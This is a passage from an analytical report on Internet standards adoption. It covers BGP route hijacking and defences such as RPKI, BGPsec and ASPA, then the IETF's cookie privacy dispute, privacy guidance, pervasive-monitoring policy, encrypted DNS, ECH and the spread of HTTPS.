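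The attacker can do better by announcing only part of the block. Routers send traffic to the smallest announced block that contains the address, regardless of the path. If network 6 announces 1.2.3.0/24, which covers 256 of the bank's addresses, it receives traffic for them from everywhere the announcement spreads, even from network 2, which is next to the bank.

Some diversions are accidents. Suppose network 6 also buys service from network 3 and mistakenly passes the routes it learns there to network 4. The path "6 3 2 1" is genuine, but the result is a route leak, in which a small customer carries traffic between two large carriers.

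### Checking who may announce a block

Origin validation deals with the simplest of these attacks. It relies on the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI), whose certificates tie address blocks to their holders. The bank publishes a signed Route Origin Authorization (ROA), which names the network that may announce its block and the smallest piece of the block that network may announce. Under RFC 6811, published in 2013, other networks check the last number in each path and the size of the block against the published ROAs, and can drop announcements that conflict with them. If a block has no ROA, they accept the announcement as before.

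| What network 6 announces | Whose traffic it diverts | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| Whole block, path "6" | Networks 4 and 5 | Invalid |
| 256-address piece, path "6" | Networks 2 to 5 | Invalid |
| Whole block, path "6 1" | Networks 4 and 5 | Valid |
| 256-address piece, path "6 1" | Networks 2 to 5 | Invalid, unless the bank authorised pieces that small |

The path "6 1" is a forged-origin path, in which network 6 falsely announces a direct connection to the bank. It passes origin validation because the last number is correct.

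In August 2022, attackers used a forged origin against Celer Bridge, a cryptocurrency service that relied on Amazon's network. Amazon was announcing a large block of addresses but had authorised announcements of pieces as small as 256 addresses. According to Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes* (2026), the attackers announced one such piece with an Amazon network number at the end of the path, sent Celer's users to a fake site and stole about $235,000 in under two and a half hours. A stricter authorisation would have made that announcement invalid, but the attackers could still have forged a route to the whole block.

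Forging the origin makes the path one step longer, so networks choose it less often. *BGP Security in Partial Deployment* (Lychev, Goldberg and Schapira, 2013) simulated the attack on a map of 39,056 networks and found that if every network checked origins and did nothing else, at least 60% of networks on average would still choose the true route. *Securing BGP ASAP* (Furuness, Morris and colleagues, 2025) found in simulation that a forged origin draws traffic from about 30% of networks, however many of them check origins. To reduce that share, networks have to check more of the path.

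### Why BGPsec gives early adopters little

Under BGPsec (RFC 8205, 2017), each network signs the announcement before passing it on, so the receiver can check that every network on the path sent it. Network 6 can't forge the signed path "6 1" because it doesn't have network 1's private key.

This works only if every network on the path takes part. If one doesn't, the announcement continues as ordinary BGP. If a fraction p of networks has adopted BGPsec, independently of each other, the chance that all n networks on a path have done so is

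pⁿ

The path from network 5 to the bank has four networks on it. At 50% adoption, the chance that all four sign is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. Adoption has to reach 84% before the chance is even. (Real adopters would not be independent, and large carriers are on many paths, so signed paths could be more common than this.)

Even a fully signed path may not protect the networks that use it. Suppose networks 1 to 5 all use BGPsec. Network 6 sends network 4 the path "6 1" with no signatures, as a network without BGPsec would. Network 4 can't reject every unsigned route without losing contact with the networks that don't sign. It has a signed route through its peer and an unsigned one through its customer, and if it ranks revenue above security, it chooses the forged route. Lychev and colleagues call this a protocol downgrade attack.

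The outcome therefore depends on how highly operators rank security, and the IETF's design lets each operator decide. The simulations compared three rankings, and an earlier survey had asked 100 operators which they would use. The gains for content providers appeared in a simulated rollout among large networks and their customers.

| Where security ranks | Operators who would choose it | Most networks that could keep the true route, whoever adopts | Minimum gain for 17 large content providers |
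|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First | 10% | About 100% | 26 points |
| After business, before path length | 20% | 89% | 9.4 points |
| After business and path length | 41% | 75% | 4 points |

The other 29 operators didn't answer. Under the most popular ranking, BGPsec could add at most 15 percentage points to the 60% that origin validation already protects, whichever networks adopted it. When security was ranked first and half of all networks took part, the average gain across all destinations was about 24 points.

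Operators have good reasons not to put security first when choosing routes while few other networks have adopted BGPsec. They would lose paying traffic, use more expensive routes, and might disrupt load balancing. These losses would shrink if nearly every network adopted BGPsec, but networks have little reason to adopt it until others rank security highly.

Lychev and colleagues found that having the largest carriers adopt first, as earlier studies had recommended, would achieve almost nothing under the rankings that operators prefer. When the 13 largest carriers and their customers at the edge of the Internet, about 20% of all networks, all adopted, the adopters gained less than 0.2 points on average. Most networks have to pay to reach a large carrier, so a false route through a customer or peer looks cheaper. Starting with the 13 largest second-tier carriers did better, but the gain was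 still only about one point.

Adopting BGPsec can also harm networks that haven't adopted it. In one simulated case, a Polish provider had a legitimate three-step path to a music service and ignored a forged five-step path. Its upstream provider then adopted BGPsec and switched to a longer, signed route. This lengthened the Polish provider's legitimate path to six steps, so it chose the forged one.

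The IETF standardised BGPsec four years after these results came out. Furuness and colleagues report that it is still not deployed. A participant at a routing security meeting remarked that the major vendors are not implementing it (IETF, 2025). As with IPsec, the IETF worked on the problem, but BGPsec is of little use until most of the Internet has adopted it.

### What ASPA checks instead

With Autonomous System Provider Authorization (ASPA), each network publishes one signed list of its providers in the RPKI, and BGP messages need no signatures. Other networks use the lists to check whether a path makes commercial sense. A normal path climbs from customers to providers, may cross once between peers, and then descends to customers. A path that descends and climbs again has passed through a customer that should not be carrying the traffic.

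The specification by Azimov, Bogomazov and colleagues (2026), *BGP AS_PATH Verification Based on Autonomous System Provider Authorization (ASPA) Objects*, has a simple rule for a route that arrives from a customer or peer: every step has to climb. When network 6 sends network 4 a route to the bank, network 4 makes these checks:

1. For the path "6 1", it looks up network 1's list, which contains only network 2. Network 6 is not on it, so the route is invalid.
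2. For the longer forgery "6 2 1", the step from 1 to 2 is fine. Network 2's list contains only network 3, so this route is invalid too.
3. If network 2 hasn't published a list, the result for "6 2 1" is "unknown", and the draft recommends treating the route as if it were valid.

The same checks catch the accidental leak "6 3 2 1" if network 3 has declared that it has no providers. BGPsec would not catch it, because every network on that path did send the route.

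ASPA can help as soon as two networks use it. If the bank publishes a list and network 4 checks it, network 4 will detect the forged path "6 1" whatever the other networks do. At 50% adoption, the chance that two given networks both take part is 25%, while the chance that four all do is 6%. At 10% adoption, the chances are 1% and 0.01%. The attacker can still try a longer path, but each additional network on the true route that publishes a list blocks another forgery.

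Furuness and colleagues tested these defences on a 2024 map of the Internet, with 1,000 simulated attacks for each setting. BGPsec protected against forged origins less than any other defence they tested. ASPA worked well when adopters were chosen at random and also when none of the largest carriers took part. Two earlier studies had found ASPA ineffective without those carriers, but one of them had let only the victim publish a list, which would hide much of the benefit of adoption by networks in the middle.

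But ASPA hardly helped when only networks at the edge adopted it. For example, network 5 receives the false route from its provider, network 4, as "4 6 1". If network 4 has published no list, network 5 can't detect that the route should never have come through network 6. Edge networks can publish lists that help others protect them, but networks further in have to do the checking.

The simulations are probably too favourable to ASPA at low adoption, because they assume that every network checks origins, that the victim has always adopted ASPA, and that every adopter publishes a list and checks other networks' lists. They also show that once adoption approaches 20%, an attacker does better with the shortest path that ASPA will accept than with a simple forged origin, and the difference is large by 50%.

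ASPA also can't stop a provider from deceiving its own customers. If network 4 falsely told network 5 that it had a direct link to the bank, the path "4 1" would look like an ordinary connection between peers. Azimov and colleagues consider this unrealistic, because the customer has a contract and can sue or leave. Furuness and colleagues reply that such attacks happen, and that lawsuits across borders are a poor substitute for a technical check. They propose adding customers and peers to the published lists, and the routing security group is discussing a similar extension.

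### Cheaper checks that operators leave off

Two defences in the same study need no certificates. In one, a provider drops any route from a customer that has no customers of its own if the path contains another network's number. For example, network 6 has no customers, so its provider, network 4, has no reason to accept the path "6 1" from it. The IETF already recommends this filter, and it is easy to maintain, but at least one very large carrier wasn't using it in 2019. As with BGPsec, the benefit goes largely to other providers' customers, though this filter, unlike BGPsec, is inexpensive.

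The other is a check that the first number in a path belongs to the neighbour that sent it. Without it, network 6 can leave out its own number and send just "1", a shorter forged path that still passes origin validation. BGP's 2006 specification says only that a router MAY make this check. Juniper's routers and the free program BIRD leave it off by default. Cisco's routers have it on by default, but an operator who needs to turn it off for one neighbour has to turn it off for all of them. Furuness and colleagues estimate that leaving out the number could increase an attacker's success by up to 20%, assuming that no network makes the check.

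The problem comes directly from the text of a standard, as critics of optional security would expect, and it is easier to blame on the IETF than BGPsec's fate is. The July 2026 ASPA draft changes the MAY to a SHOULD, except at some Internet exchanges, where many networks connect and the exchange's server may deliberately leave out its number.

### Signing has outrun checking

A signed authorisation has no effect unless other networks check routes against it. In a review for APNIC (2026), the engineer Job Snijders counted 344,209 signed authorisations at the end of 2025, up 23% in a year. By February, 60.3% of IPv4 routes were valid, 37.7% had no authorisation and 2.0% conflicted with one, according to APNIC's *Routing security in APAC* (2026).

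Estimates of checking are lower and vary a lot. The lowest common figure is 12.3%, which *An Introspective Analysis of RPKI Security* (2024) traces to RoVista, a 2023 project that combined records of invalid routes with active tests. It is the share of the networks RoVista analysed that fully enforced the check. Ipregistry repeated the number in July 2026 without mentioning its age. *Learning to Identify Conflicts in RPKI* (2025) gives a higher figure for major operators.

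| What the measurement counted | Share that checks | Date |
|---|---:|---|
| Networks analysed by RoVista | 12.3% | 2023 |
| 413 major operators | 33% | January 2024 |
| Vantage points used by APNIC Labs | 26.6% | Early 2026 |
| 19 of the largest carriers | 63% | Data used in the 2025 NDSS study |

These figures are compatible because they count different things. A simple count of networks also understates the protection. In the example, only network 4 passes on routes from the attacker, network 6. If network 4 checks origins, it blocks network 6's false claim to the block and protects everyone, even though only one network in six is checking.

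Measurements of actual traffic show a similar effect. *Beyond the Next Hop* (2026) reports that when the transit provider Angola Cables apparently tightened its checks, the number of invalid routes visible through it fell from about 200 to about 60 within a day. Over the whole study, the share of test traces that headed towards an invalid origin fell from 17.9% to 14.0%, so carriers that check origins have not completely solved the problem.

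Operators sign first because signing is easy and carries little risk. If they check routes, they may drop traffic that their own customers want. Some authorisations are wrong and make legitimate routes appear invalid. In one case, a faulty authorisation took North Korea's four IPv4 routes offline. APNIC also lists old customer systems and incomplete checking among customers as reasons for delay.

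DNSSEC has the opposite imbalance, with more checking than signing. Its main outage risk falls on the domain owner who signs, while in origin validation it falls on the operator who checks. In both systems, the side facing that risk has moved more slowly.

ASPA is much further behind. At the start of 2026, Snijders found records for about 0.5% of networks. By 26 July, 2.54% of networks (2,229) had published them, according to Ipregistry. Far fewer can be checking the records, because most routers don't yet support ASPA.

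### China and Indonesia

Signing can spread quickly if one organisation does it for many networks, as happened in China. Between April and July 2026, the share of China's routes with authorisations rose from 4% to 81%, according to Kentik's *China Rolls out the ROAs*. The national registry, CNNIC, published the authorisations for the country's large providers. CNNIC's entries rose from 2,336 to 95,535, and one signed file grew from 69 entries to 19,975. The change raised coverage across the Asia-Pacific region from 55% to 77%.

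Networks did not wait for their neighbours in a long cascade. The figures cover only signing, which makes Chinese addresses safer wherever networks check origins. They don't show that Chinese networks now check other networks' origins. APNIC measured checking at 13.2% across the Asia-Pacific region in early 2026.

Indonesia has worked on both signing and filtering. Its registry made signing easier, gave members badges for doing it and emailed those whose routes were still unprotected. Coverage rose from 1% in November 2020 to 86% in February 2025, according to MANRS's *Routing Security SIG at APRICOT 2026, Jakarta, Indonesia* (2026). APNIC puts the early 2025 figure at just over 60%, but both sources put coverage at around 90% a year later. The national Internet exchange began dropping invalid routes in 2023 and now does so for more than 790 connected networks.

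Even so, APNIC's measure of origin validation in Indonesia is only a little over 22%. An exchange can filter the routes that pass through it, but its members also receive routes from other providers. Still, one decision at the exchange removed invalid routes for hundreds of networks that had not each set up validation. Neither country had to wait for the IETF to change the standard.

### Two implementations before publication

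The IETF group responsible for this work, SIDR Operations (SIDROPS), won't send a protocol specification to the steering group until at least two implementations work together. Its new charter, on the IETF page *SIDR Operations (sidrops)*, justifies this rule by the importance of routing security to "the overall stability of the Internet". A security group has thus asked for more running code than the IETF's general rules require, for the sake of security, which is close to the reverse of the complaint that running code holds security back.

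The rule took five years to adopt. Snijders (2020), in *proposal to update SIDROPS charter*, argued that a similar requirement in the main routing group had greatly improved that group's specifications and made them easier to deploy. The discussion resumed in 2023, and Kumari (2023), in *Requiring Two Implementations*, quotes messages that contain most of the arguments.

Supporters gave practical reasons. An engineer at Amazon said he used implementation reports in his daily work. Ties de Kock, of the European address registry, described a fault that joint testing would have caught. At least one program that checks RPKI records produced broken output for certain ASPA records, and the fault reached live systems. A one-off demonstration would not have been enough to find it, because other people have to be able to connect the software to their own and keep it running.

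The objections were practical as well:

- **There may not be two teams.** Tim Bruijnzeels pointed out that only two open-source programs let an address holder run its own certificate authority, and one of them was no longer actively maintained.
- **An urgent fix could get stuck.** Andrew Newton wanted an escape hatch for specifications that could not wait for a formal report. He also found the demand to test "every aspect" too vague without a list.
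- **A written rule may be unnecessary.** Warren Kumari discovered that the main routing group's requirement was a tradition and wasn't in its charter. He suggested that SIDROPS could do the same and avoid arguments about wording.

In November 2025 the group was still debating what would count as two implementations. Some participants wanted two clients and two servers, while others would accept one of each. Two participants wanted the software to be available for public evaluation, but Snijders thought it didn't matter whether it was open or closed. Another participant warned against making the rules too precise. The wording in the final charter is "at least two interoperable implementations", which leaves most of these details open. The charter has no written exception for emergencies.

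The lack of an exception could matter if the group had to replace the cryptography in RPKI quickly. The group is already discussing quantum-resistant signatures, according to the July minutes (IETF, 2026). But any replacement needs software before it can protect anyone, and operators are free to use a draft. The rule delays the RFC, but that delays protection only if vendors or operators are waiting for it.

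### Whether the rule delayed ASPA

ASPA is the first important test. An author asked for a last call on the path-checking draft in January 2023 (IETF, 2023), and the chairs reissued the call in March. More than three years later, the draft was in last call again. Bruijnzeels calls the process long "even by IETF measures" in *ASPA RPKI BGP Path Verification* (2026).

The new rule may have added some months, but it can't explain most of the three years, because the charter changed only around the end of 2025. By March 2026, the chairs considered ASPA's three main documents ready for last call and were polishing the implementation reports, according to that month's IETF (2026) minutes.

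Operators did not have to wait for publication to use ASPA. YYCIX, an Internet exchange, began using it in 2023. By July 2026 there were five open implementations of path checking and about 2,400 published ASPA records, according to Snijders (2026), in *Coordinating ASPA Publication*. Testing for one of the three documents had also exposed an ambiguity about how a router should respond when its supply of RPKI data has to restart. The fault was minor, but it was the sort of problem that the rule is meant to uncover before publication.

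There is a small sign of the opposite problem, where an unfinished standard delays software. BIRD's developers have ASPA checking in a test version, but according to the draft, they expect to release it only after the IETF finalises the protocol that carries RPKI data to routers. That protocol in turn needs software before it can proceed. Test versions can meet this need, as they did here, but someone has to be willing to write them before most customers can use the result.

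As of 3 August 2026, the path-checking draft had consensus in the working group and was waiting for its formal write-up. It had not gone to the steering group, though the charter had set a target of March for that step. Cisco was testing support for path checking in its routers, and Bruijnzeels was telling operators to ask their vendors for it.

A two-implementation rule might not have saved BGPsec. Two routers can exchange signed announcements correctly in a laboratory even if the design gives a network almost no benefit when most of its neighbours don't sign. The group could have discovered this before publication only through a trial, or at least a simulation, in which most networks had not adopted BGPsec.

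## Privacy: cookies, privacy considerations and pervasive monitoring

Cookies, the small pieces of data by which a website recognises a returning browser, were in use before the IETF had a standard for them, whereas BGPsec was a finished standard with almost no users. In 1997 the IETF tried to add a privacy protection to cookies. The browser makers left it out, and in 2011 the IETF published a new standard that described what browsers actually did.

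### How a cookie follows a reader

HTTP alone gives a server no way to link one request to another, so an online shop can't tell that the person paying is the one who filled the basket. Netscape solved this with cookies in its first browser, released in September 1994. A cookie is a short piece of text, such as "id=4821", that the server sends and the browser returns with each later request to that server. Netscape first used cookies to find out whether visitors to its own site had been there before, according to *The Role of Institutions in the Design of Communication Technologies* (Shah and Kesan, 2001).

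A browser returns a cookie only to the site that set it, or to related servers in the same domain. The New York Times therefore can't read ESPN's cookies. But a web page can include parts that come from other companies, and Shah and Kesan describe how DoubleClick, which supplied advertising banners to both sites, could use this:

1. A reader opens a page on ESPN's site, which tells the browser to fetch a banner from DoubleClick.
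2. The browser requests the banner, normally giving the address of the ESPN page. DoubleClick sends the banner and a cookie, say "id=4821".
3. The next day the reader opens a New York Times article that also has a DoubleClick banner. The browser requests the banner and sends the article's address along with the cookie.
4. DoubleClick can now record that browser 4821 visited both pages, and can add every other page that carries its banners.

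Engineers call this a third-party cookie because it comes from a company whose site the reader never chose to visit. The rule about who may read a cookie works as intended here, but it gives no protection because DoubleClick is the same site both times. The profile has no name attached until the reader gives their name to a site that shares it.

### The default that browser makers refused

In 1995 David Kristol of Bell Labs proposed a simpler mechanism to the IETF, called State-Info. That December he took charge of a small group formed to choose between three proposals. Its members at first favored a new design but soon settled on Netscape's, because it already ran in the browser that dominated the market. This choice weakened privacy somewhat. Kristol had recommended that browsers discard State-Info data when they closed, so an advertiser could have followed a reader for one session, but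 not for months.

Early in 1996 Koen Holtman, a member of the group, realized that third-party cookies could be used to build profiles. Hardly anyone in the group had heard of advertising networks, and DoubleClick had become a company only that January. The group added a rule that browsers must reject third-party cookies unless the user switched them on. The steering group wanted stricter wording. The specification was essentially complete after seven months, but it took another seven to appear as RFC 2109, in February 1997. By then Microsoft's Internet Explorer was a serious competitor to Netscape, and advertising companies had built businesses on third-party cookies.

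Dwight Merriman of DoubleClick objected that the rule amounted to a ban, because "99% of the population will see no reason to change the default". He was probably right that few people would change it. The statistics company WebSideStory later counted more than a billion page views and found that users rejected fewer than 1% of cookies. But if hardly anyone changes a default, leaving third-party cookies on also makes the decision for nearly everyone. Yaron Goland of Microsoft worried about small sites that depended on advertising. The rule's supporters replied that the advertisements would still appear and only businesses that relied on tracking would suffer.

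Dan Jaye suggested a compromise called certified cookies. A cookie would carry a signed statement of how its sender would use the information, an outside agency would audit the sender, and the browser would accept or reject the cookie according to the user's settings. The working group liked the idea as an addition but kept its default. By August 1997 participants were repeating the same arguments, so Kristol took the privacy rules out of the draft until the group had agreed on the rest. When he put them back in February 1998, nobody objected. The steering group then held the document for about two years, apparently because it wanted stronger guidance on the use of cookies. The document came out as RFC 2965 in October 2000 with the default unchanged.

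Netscape and Microsoft both left third-party cookies on. Kristol thought their reason was commercial. The companies gave browsers away and sold server software, so their paying customers were websites, which wanted advertising income. One opponent of the standard, who worked for a major vendor, had more or less told him that the vendor would never support it.

Compatibility was also an obstacle. RFC 2109 added new fields to Netscape's cookies, and browsers handled these fields inconsistently. In a test in October 1996, Holtman found that Internet Explorer sent back "Max-Age=15552000", one of the new fields, in place of the cookie. The working group had already finished its last call, so testing against existing browsers earlier would have saved it years of work. RFC 2965 avoided the fault by using separate headers, but websites would have had to send both kinds of cookie during a long changeover,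 with little benefit to themselves.

Browser makers could still have blocked third-party cookies without adopting the rest of the standard, since blocking them needs no new header. They decided not to. Netscape added a setting that blocked them but left it off by default.

### Would earlier review have helped?

In the cookie case, rough consensus and running code conflicted. For years, the working group and the steering group backed a protection that the two largest vendors opposed. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that the IETF's process defers safety. It fits better with the weaker claim that the IETF has little power over software people already use, although the IETF's delays also gave the opposition time to grow.

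Shah and Kesan argue that the IETF could have found and fixed the flaws if cookies had gone through its process before browsers adopted them. Their claim that it could have found the flaws is convincing, since the group noticed the problem within about three months of starting work. It is less certain that the IETF could have fixed them. Netscape believed its survival depended on being first, and Shah and Kesan say that it would not spend money on unprofitable protections. Even if Netscape's first browser had blocked third-party cookies, a default is easy to change, and both companies would have had the same reason to change it once advertisers asked.

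Still, timing could have made a difference. In 1994 no advertising network depended on third-party cookies, so blocking them then would not have hurt any existing business. Advertisers would later have had to ask for a visible loss of privacy, which is harder to defend than leaving things as they were.

The standard also had effects beyond its adoption. Its publication prompted many press articles, and the US Federal Trade Commission held hearings on online privacy. Shah and Kesan credit the hearings with pushing browser makers to add cookie controls and explain them better. In January 2000, DoubleClick's merger with Abacus Direct, which ran a marketing database, led to a federal investigation, so the danger Holtman had described in theory was now a practical one.

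During the 1997 arguments, somebody asked the IETF simply to document how cookies worked in practice, but nobody volunteered. RFC 6265 documented that practice in April 2011 and replaced RFC 2965. It warns about third-party cookies but leaves each browser to choose its own policy.

Apple's Safari has blocked all third-party cookies by default since 2020. Google, which earns most of its money from advertising, spent years planning to remove them from Chrome and dropped the plan in 2025. Both companies work from the same standards, so the difference has more to do with how they make money.

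### Nine threats and a list of questions

The IETF's 2003 security guidelines were little help with a problem like this, because DoubleClick was at one end of the connection and not an attacker in the middle. *Report from the Internet Privacy Workshop* (Cooper) describes a December 2010 workshop that proposed guidance for protocol designers and a team to review drafts. The guidance came out in July 2013 as RFC 6973, *Privacy Considerations for Internet Protocols* (Cooper, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2013), which describes nine threats. The first four can also be security threats, and the other five are mainly about privacy.

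| Threat | What happens |
|---|---|
| Surveillance | Someone monitors a person's communications or activities |
| Stored data compromise | Someone gets into poorly protected records |
| Intrusion | Unwanted messages or attacks disturb a person |
| Misattribution | Someone connects one person's data or actions with another person |
| Correlation | Someone combines separate pieces of information about a person |
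| Identification | Someone links information to a particular person |
| Secondary use | A collector uses data for a new purpose without consent |
| Disclosure | Someone reveals facts that change how others judge a person |
| Exclusion | People can't learn what others hold about them, or influence its use |

DoubleClick's profiles involve correlation and exclusion, and selling them would be a secondary use, none of which requires a break-in. Cooper and colleagues use "observers" for parties that legitimately receive or carry a message and can collect information from it.

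Even a security protocol can expose people in this way. To save time, a browser can resume an earlier TLS connection by sending a number or ticket that the server gave it. In the versions of TLS that Cooper and colleagues discuss, this identifier travels unencrypted, so an eavesdropper who can't read either connection can still tell that the same browser made both.

RFC 6973 then lists questions for authors. Which identifiers does the protocol use, and could it do without some of them? Can someone use them to connect one visit with another? How long do they last? What does each party learn, including those in the middle? What control does the user have? Another question is especially relevant to the cookie dispute. If the default setting reveals more than the minimum, authors should explain why they chose it.

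If Netscape had answered these questions in 1994, the answers would have exposed the problem. They might not have changed the product, because RFC 6973 calls for reasons but recommends no particular practice. A truthful author could have replied that advertisers preferred the less private setting.

Cooper and colleagues examine a harder case, services that show friends whether someone is online. The IETF had considered privacy from the start, and users have to approve each person who can see their status. But the server in the middle has access to everything, and users can't check that it respects their choices. Cooper and colleagues call the usual design "nearly a worst-case scenario" for privacy, even though almost every such service asks for permission.

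### Guidance without a required section

RFC 6973 does not require authors to include a privacy section. They can discuss privacy in its own section, in the security section or throughout the document. Some documents need no discussion of privacy, and RFC 6973 gives the specification for Opus, an audio compression format, as an example. Tschofenig (2014), a co-author, described RFC 6973 in a presentation as guidance and "not a mandate". The decision not to require a privacy section was "hard-fought", according to the IETF's *Lessons from RFC 6973*, slides from a 2016 meeting.

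The best available count comes from *Reviewing for Privacy in Internet and Web Standard-Setting* (Doty, 2015), which searched for words rather than sections in the texts published by the IETF and the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). At the time, the W3C required neither a security nor a privacy section.

| Body | Documents that mention security | Documents that mention privacy |
|---|---:|---:|
| IETF, where a security section is compulsory | Nearly 100% | About 20% |
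| W3C, where neither section was compulsory | About 35% | About 20% |

Any RFC with a privacy section mentions privacy, so at most about a fifth of RFCs could have had one at the time. Doty's search covers little more than a year after RFC 6973 came out, too short a time to judge that RFC's effect.

The comparison also helps fill a gap in the research on security sections, which hadn't compared the IETF with a similar body that had no mandate. The IETF and the W3C mention privacy about equally often, and neither required authors to discuss it. They differ greatly in how often they mention security, which only the IETF required authors to discuss. We would expect this difference if the mandate made authors write about security when they otherwise wouldn't have. It isn't proof, because the W3C writes different kinds of standards, and a mention could be a single sentence saying that there is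 nothing to discuss.

By 2016 the results of the voluntary approach were mixed. The IETF slides report that protocol designers had become more aware of privacy, and that this showed in more of the documents reaching the steering group. But authors used the checklist only occasionally, and attention to privacy still depended heavily on who was writing or reviewing. Doty reports that the privacy review team the 2010 workshop had asked for closed for lack of activity. The equivalent security team, which had used free lunches to attract people early on, survived, and two area directors could hold up documents that ignored its concerns.

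In September 2013 the IETF draft *Privacy Requirements for IETF Protocols* proposed going beyond guidance by making a set of privacy-protecting design choices Best Current Practice. But by then participants had a more urgent privacy problem.

### Treating mass surveillance as an attack

In June 2013, newspapers began to publish documents that Edward Snowden had taken from the US National Security Agency (NSA). The report on XKeyscore, a system for searching intercepted Internet traffic, appeared in July while the IETF was meeting in Berlin. In September, evidence emerged that the NSA had secretly weakened an encryption standard issued by the US standards agency. For people who write standards, this was an attack on their own kind of work. One participant submitted an Internet-Draft whose entire message was a six-line poem ending "we were naive / never again".

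The IETF often tests opinion in a room by asking people to hum. At a meeting of several hundred people in November 2013, Russ Housley, then chair of the IAB, asked whether they agreed that pervasive surveillance was an attack and that the IETF should add it to its threat model. Doty reports a strong hum in favour and silence against.

Six months later the IETF published this position as RFC 7258, a Best Current Practice. The RFC defines pervasive monitoring as widespread surveillance that gathers the contents of messages or data about them, such as who contacts whom. It classifies this monitoring as an attack regardless of who does it or why, because protocols can't distinguish well-intentioned monitoring from criminal monitoring that uses the same methods. Designers should make monitoring harder or more expensive where they can, but need not make it impossible. They must be able to explain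 how they considered the threat, but don't have to write a separate section about it.

The cookie standard took five and a half years from the first discussion, while RFC 7258 took 11 months from the first newspaper report, so rough consensus can produce a protection quickly. But RFC 7258 was much easier to agree on, because it committed the IETF to a principle and didn't require any company to give up a source of income. Google, for one, was already encrypting the links between its data centres and had its own reasons for keeping the NSA out.

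Encryption, the main response to pervasive monitoring, does nothing about third-party cookies, because an encrypted request for a banner ad still delivers the cookie to the advertiser. The IETF agreed most readily on protection against outsiders, whereas the cookie rule would have restricted companies that took part in the discussion and paid for the web. With only two cases, this may be a coincidence, but the economic explanation also predicts it.

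Companies that sell equipment for inspecting or storing network traffic in transit opposed end-to-end encryption because it would stop their products from working. In November 2014 the IAB nevertheless urged designers to encrypt new protocols by default. The web's move to HTTPS was the largest result, but it left two gaps that let an eavesdropper learn which site somebody was visiting.

### Encrypting the question to the resolver

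The first gap is the domain name lookup, which originally travelled unencrypted, so a provider or anyone else listening could record the name of every site a customer looked up. DNSSEC signs the answer but does not encrypt anything. Bortzmeyer (2015) analysed the problem for a new working group on DNS privacy. He modelled the analysis on the worked example in RFC 6973, so at least one group used the guidance.

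The IETF then standardised two ways to encrypt the connection between the user and the resolver. DNS over TLS (2016) uses its own port, a number that identifies which service a message is for, so a network's manager can recognise and block it. DNS over HTTPS (2018) puts the lookup inside ordinary encrypted web traffic, which makes it much harder to pick out.

Deploying encrypted DNS requires only a browser or operating system at one end and a resolver at the other, so the threshold in the adoption model is a single partner. In 2020 Mozilla began turning on DNS over HTTPS for Firefox users in the United States, usually with Cloudflare as the resolver, and Google's Chrome began using encryption whenever a user's existing resolver offered it. Most of these users did nothing, as with cookies, but this time the default protected them.

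The objections came largely from people who had relied on seeing the lookups. British Internet providers used them to block illegal material and run parental controls, and in 2019 their trade association nominated Mozilla as an "Internet villain", then withdrew the nomination after protests. Schools and companies had similar worries about their own filters. Others objected on privacy grounds. Encryption keeps out eavesdroppers, and local networks learn less, but if a browser sends everyone's lookups to one large resolver, that resolver (an "observer" in the terms of RFC 6973) learns a great deal.

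Use of encrypted DNS is still limited, at about 13% of queries in the third quarter of 2026 by TechnologyChecker's count. That count comes from Cloudflare, which promotes encrypted DNS, so the share at other resolvers may be lower.

Encryption also stops at the resolver. With the Client Subnet extension, the resolver can pass part of the user's IP address to the domain's servers so they can direct the user to a nearby copy of the site. RFC 7871 advises operators to leave this off by default because of the risk to privacy. APNIC's *Network protocols and their use* (2019) reports that operators haven't followed this advice. As with cookies, the IETF recommended a private default and the companies running the software had a reason to ignore it, though here the user gets a faster connection in return.

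Another approach is to divide the information so that no single company has all of it. Apple's Private Relay sends web traffic through two relays. The operator of the first can see the user's address but not the site, and the operator of the second can see the site but not the user's address. *Recent Trends on Privacy-Preserving Technologies under Standardization at the IETF* (2023) describes Private Relay together with MASQUE, its IETF counterpart. The method works only if the two operators don't compare records.

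### Hiding the name of the site

The second gap is in TLS. Thousands of websites can share one IP address, so a browser's opening message, the Client Hello, has to include the site's name before encryption begins. Anyone on the network path can read that name, even if the DNS lookup was encrypted.

Encrypted Client Hello (ECH) hides it as follows:

1. The site publishes a public key in its DNS records, and the browser fetches it during the lookup.
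2. The browser encrypts its real opening message, including the site's name, with that key.
3. It puts the result inside an outer message that names only the company hosting the site.
4. The host decrypts the inner message and connects the browser to the right site.

ECH is of little use without encrypted DNS, because an eavesdropper can read the site's name in an unencrypted lookup. It also needs many sites to share an outer name. Cooper and colleagues define an anonymity set as a group of people whom an observer can't tell apart, and the same idea applies to sites. If 1,000 equally popular sites share an outer name, an eavesdropper who guesses will be right once in 1,000 times, but if one of them receives 90% of the visits, guessing that site will be right nine times in ten. A site with its own IP address gains almost nothing from ECH, because the address identifies it.

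Encrypted Client Hello (ECH) favours large hosting companies, which can hide each customer among many others. A few companies can therefore deploy it for a large part of the web. Chrome, Firefox and Cloudflare all introduced support in 2023, while the specification was still an Internet-Draft. As with cookies, running code came before the standard, but this time the code protected privacy.

Because Cloudflare's customers share the same outer name, a censor who can't tell which site a reader wants can still recognise ECH and block every connection that uses it. Russia began doing this in November 2024, and its regulator advised site owners to switch ECH off.

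## Web encryption: a protection that spread

HTTPS encrypts almost everything in a visit to a website, though an eavesdropper can still read a few things, such as the site's name. Its spread is the hardest case to reconcile with the argument that the IETF's culture holds protections back. Hardly any sites used HTTPS in its first decade, but by 2025 it covered more than 95% of visits to public websites, and no law required most of those sites to switch.

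### Why one site can start alone

HTTPS sends ordinary HTTP messages through TLS. This keeps anyone between the browser and the site from reading or changing the messages, and lets the browser check that it has reached the right site (Felt, Barnes and colleagues, 2017, *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web*). To pass that check, the site needs a certificate, a signed statement from a certificate company that a particular key belongs to its domain. HTTPS doesn't protect against a dishonest site or flaws in the site's own software.

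A site can have all this without waiting for any other site. Its visitors already have browsers that support TLS, so it only has to get a certificate and turn on encryption. Netscape made both browsers and server software, so it could supply both ends of the connection from the start. DNSSEC, by contrast, needs four parties to act, according to Qrator's *Designed to protect, difficult to deploy* (2026).

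For HTTPS, the term for other adopters in the earlier adoption formula, v·k in s + v·k ≥ c, is close to zero. Suppose HTTPS costs a site 100 a year. A shop that expects to lose 500 a year without it, to stolen passwords and frightened customers, will adopt it even if no other site does. A blog that gains only 10 won't adopt it even if every other site has, but it will if the cost falls to 5. Anything that makes HTTPS cheaper can therefore work one site at a time, without a cascade.

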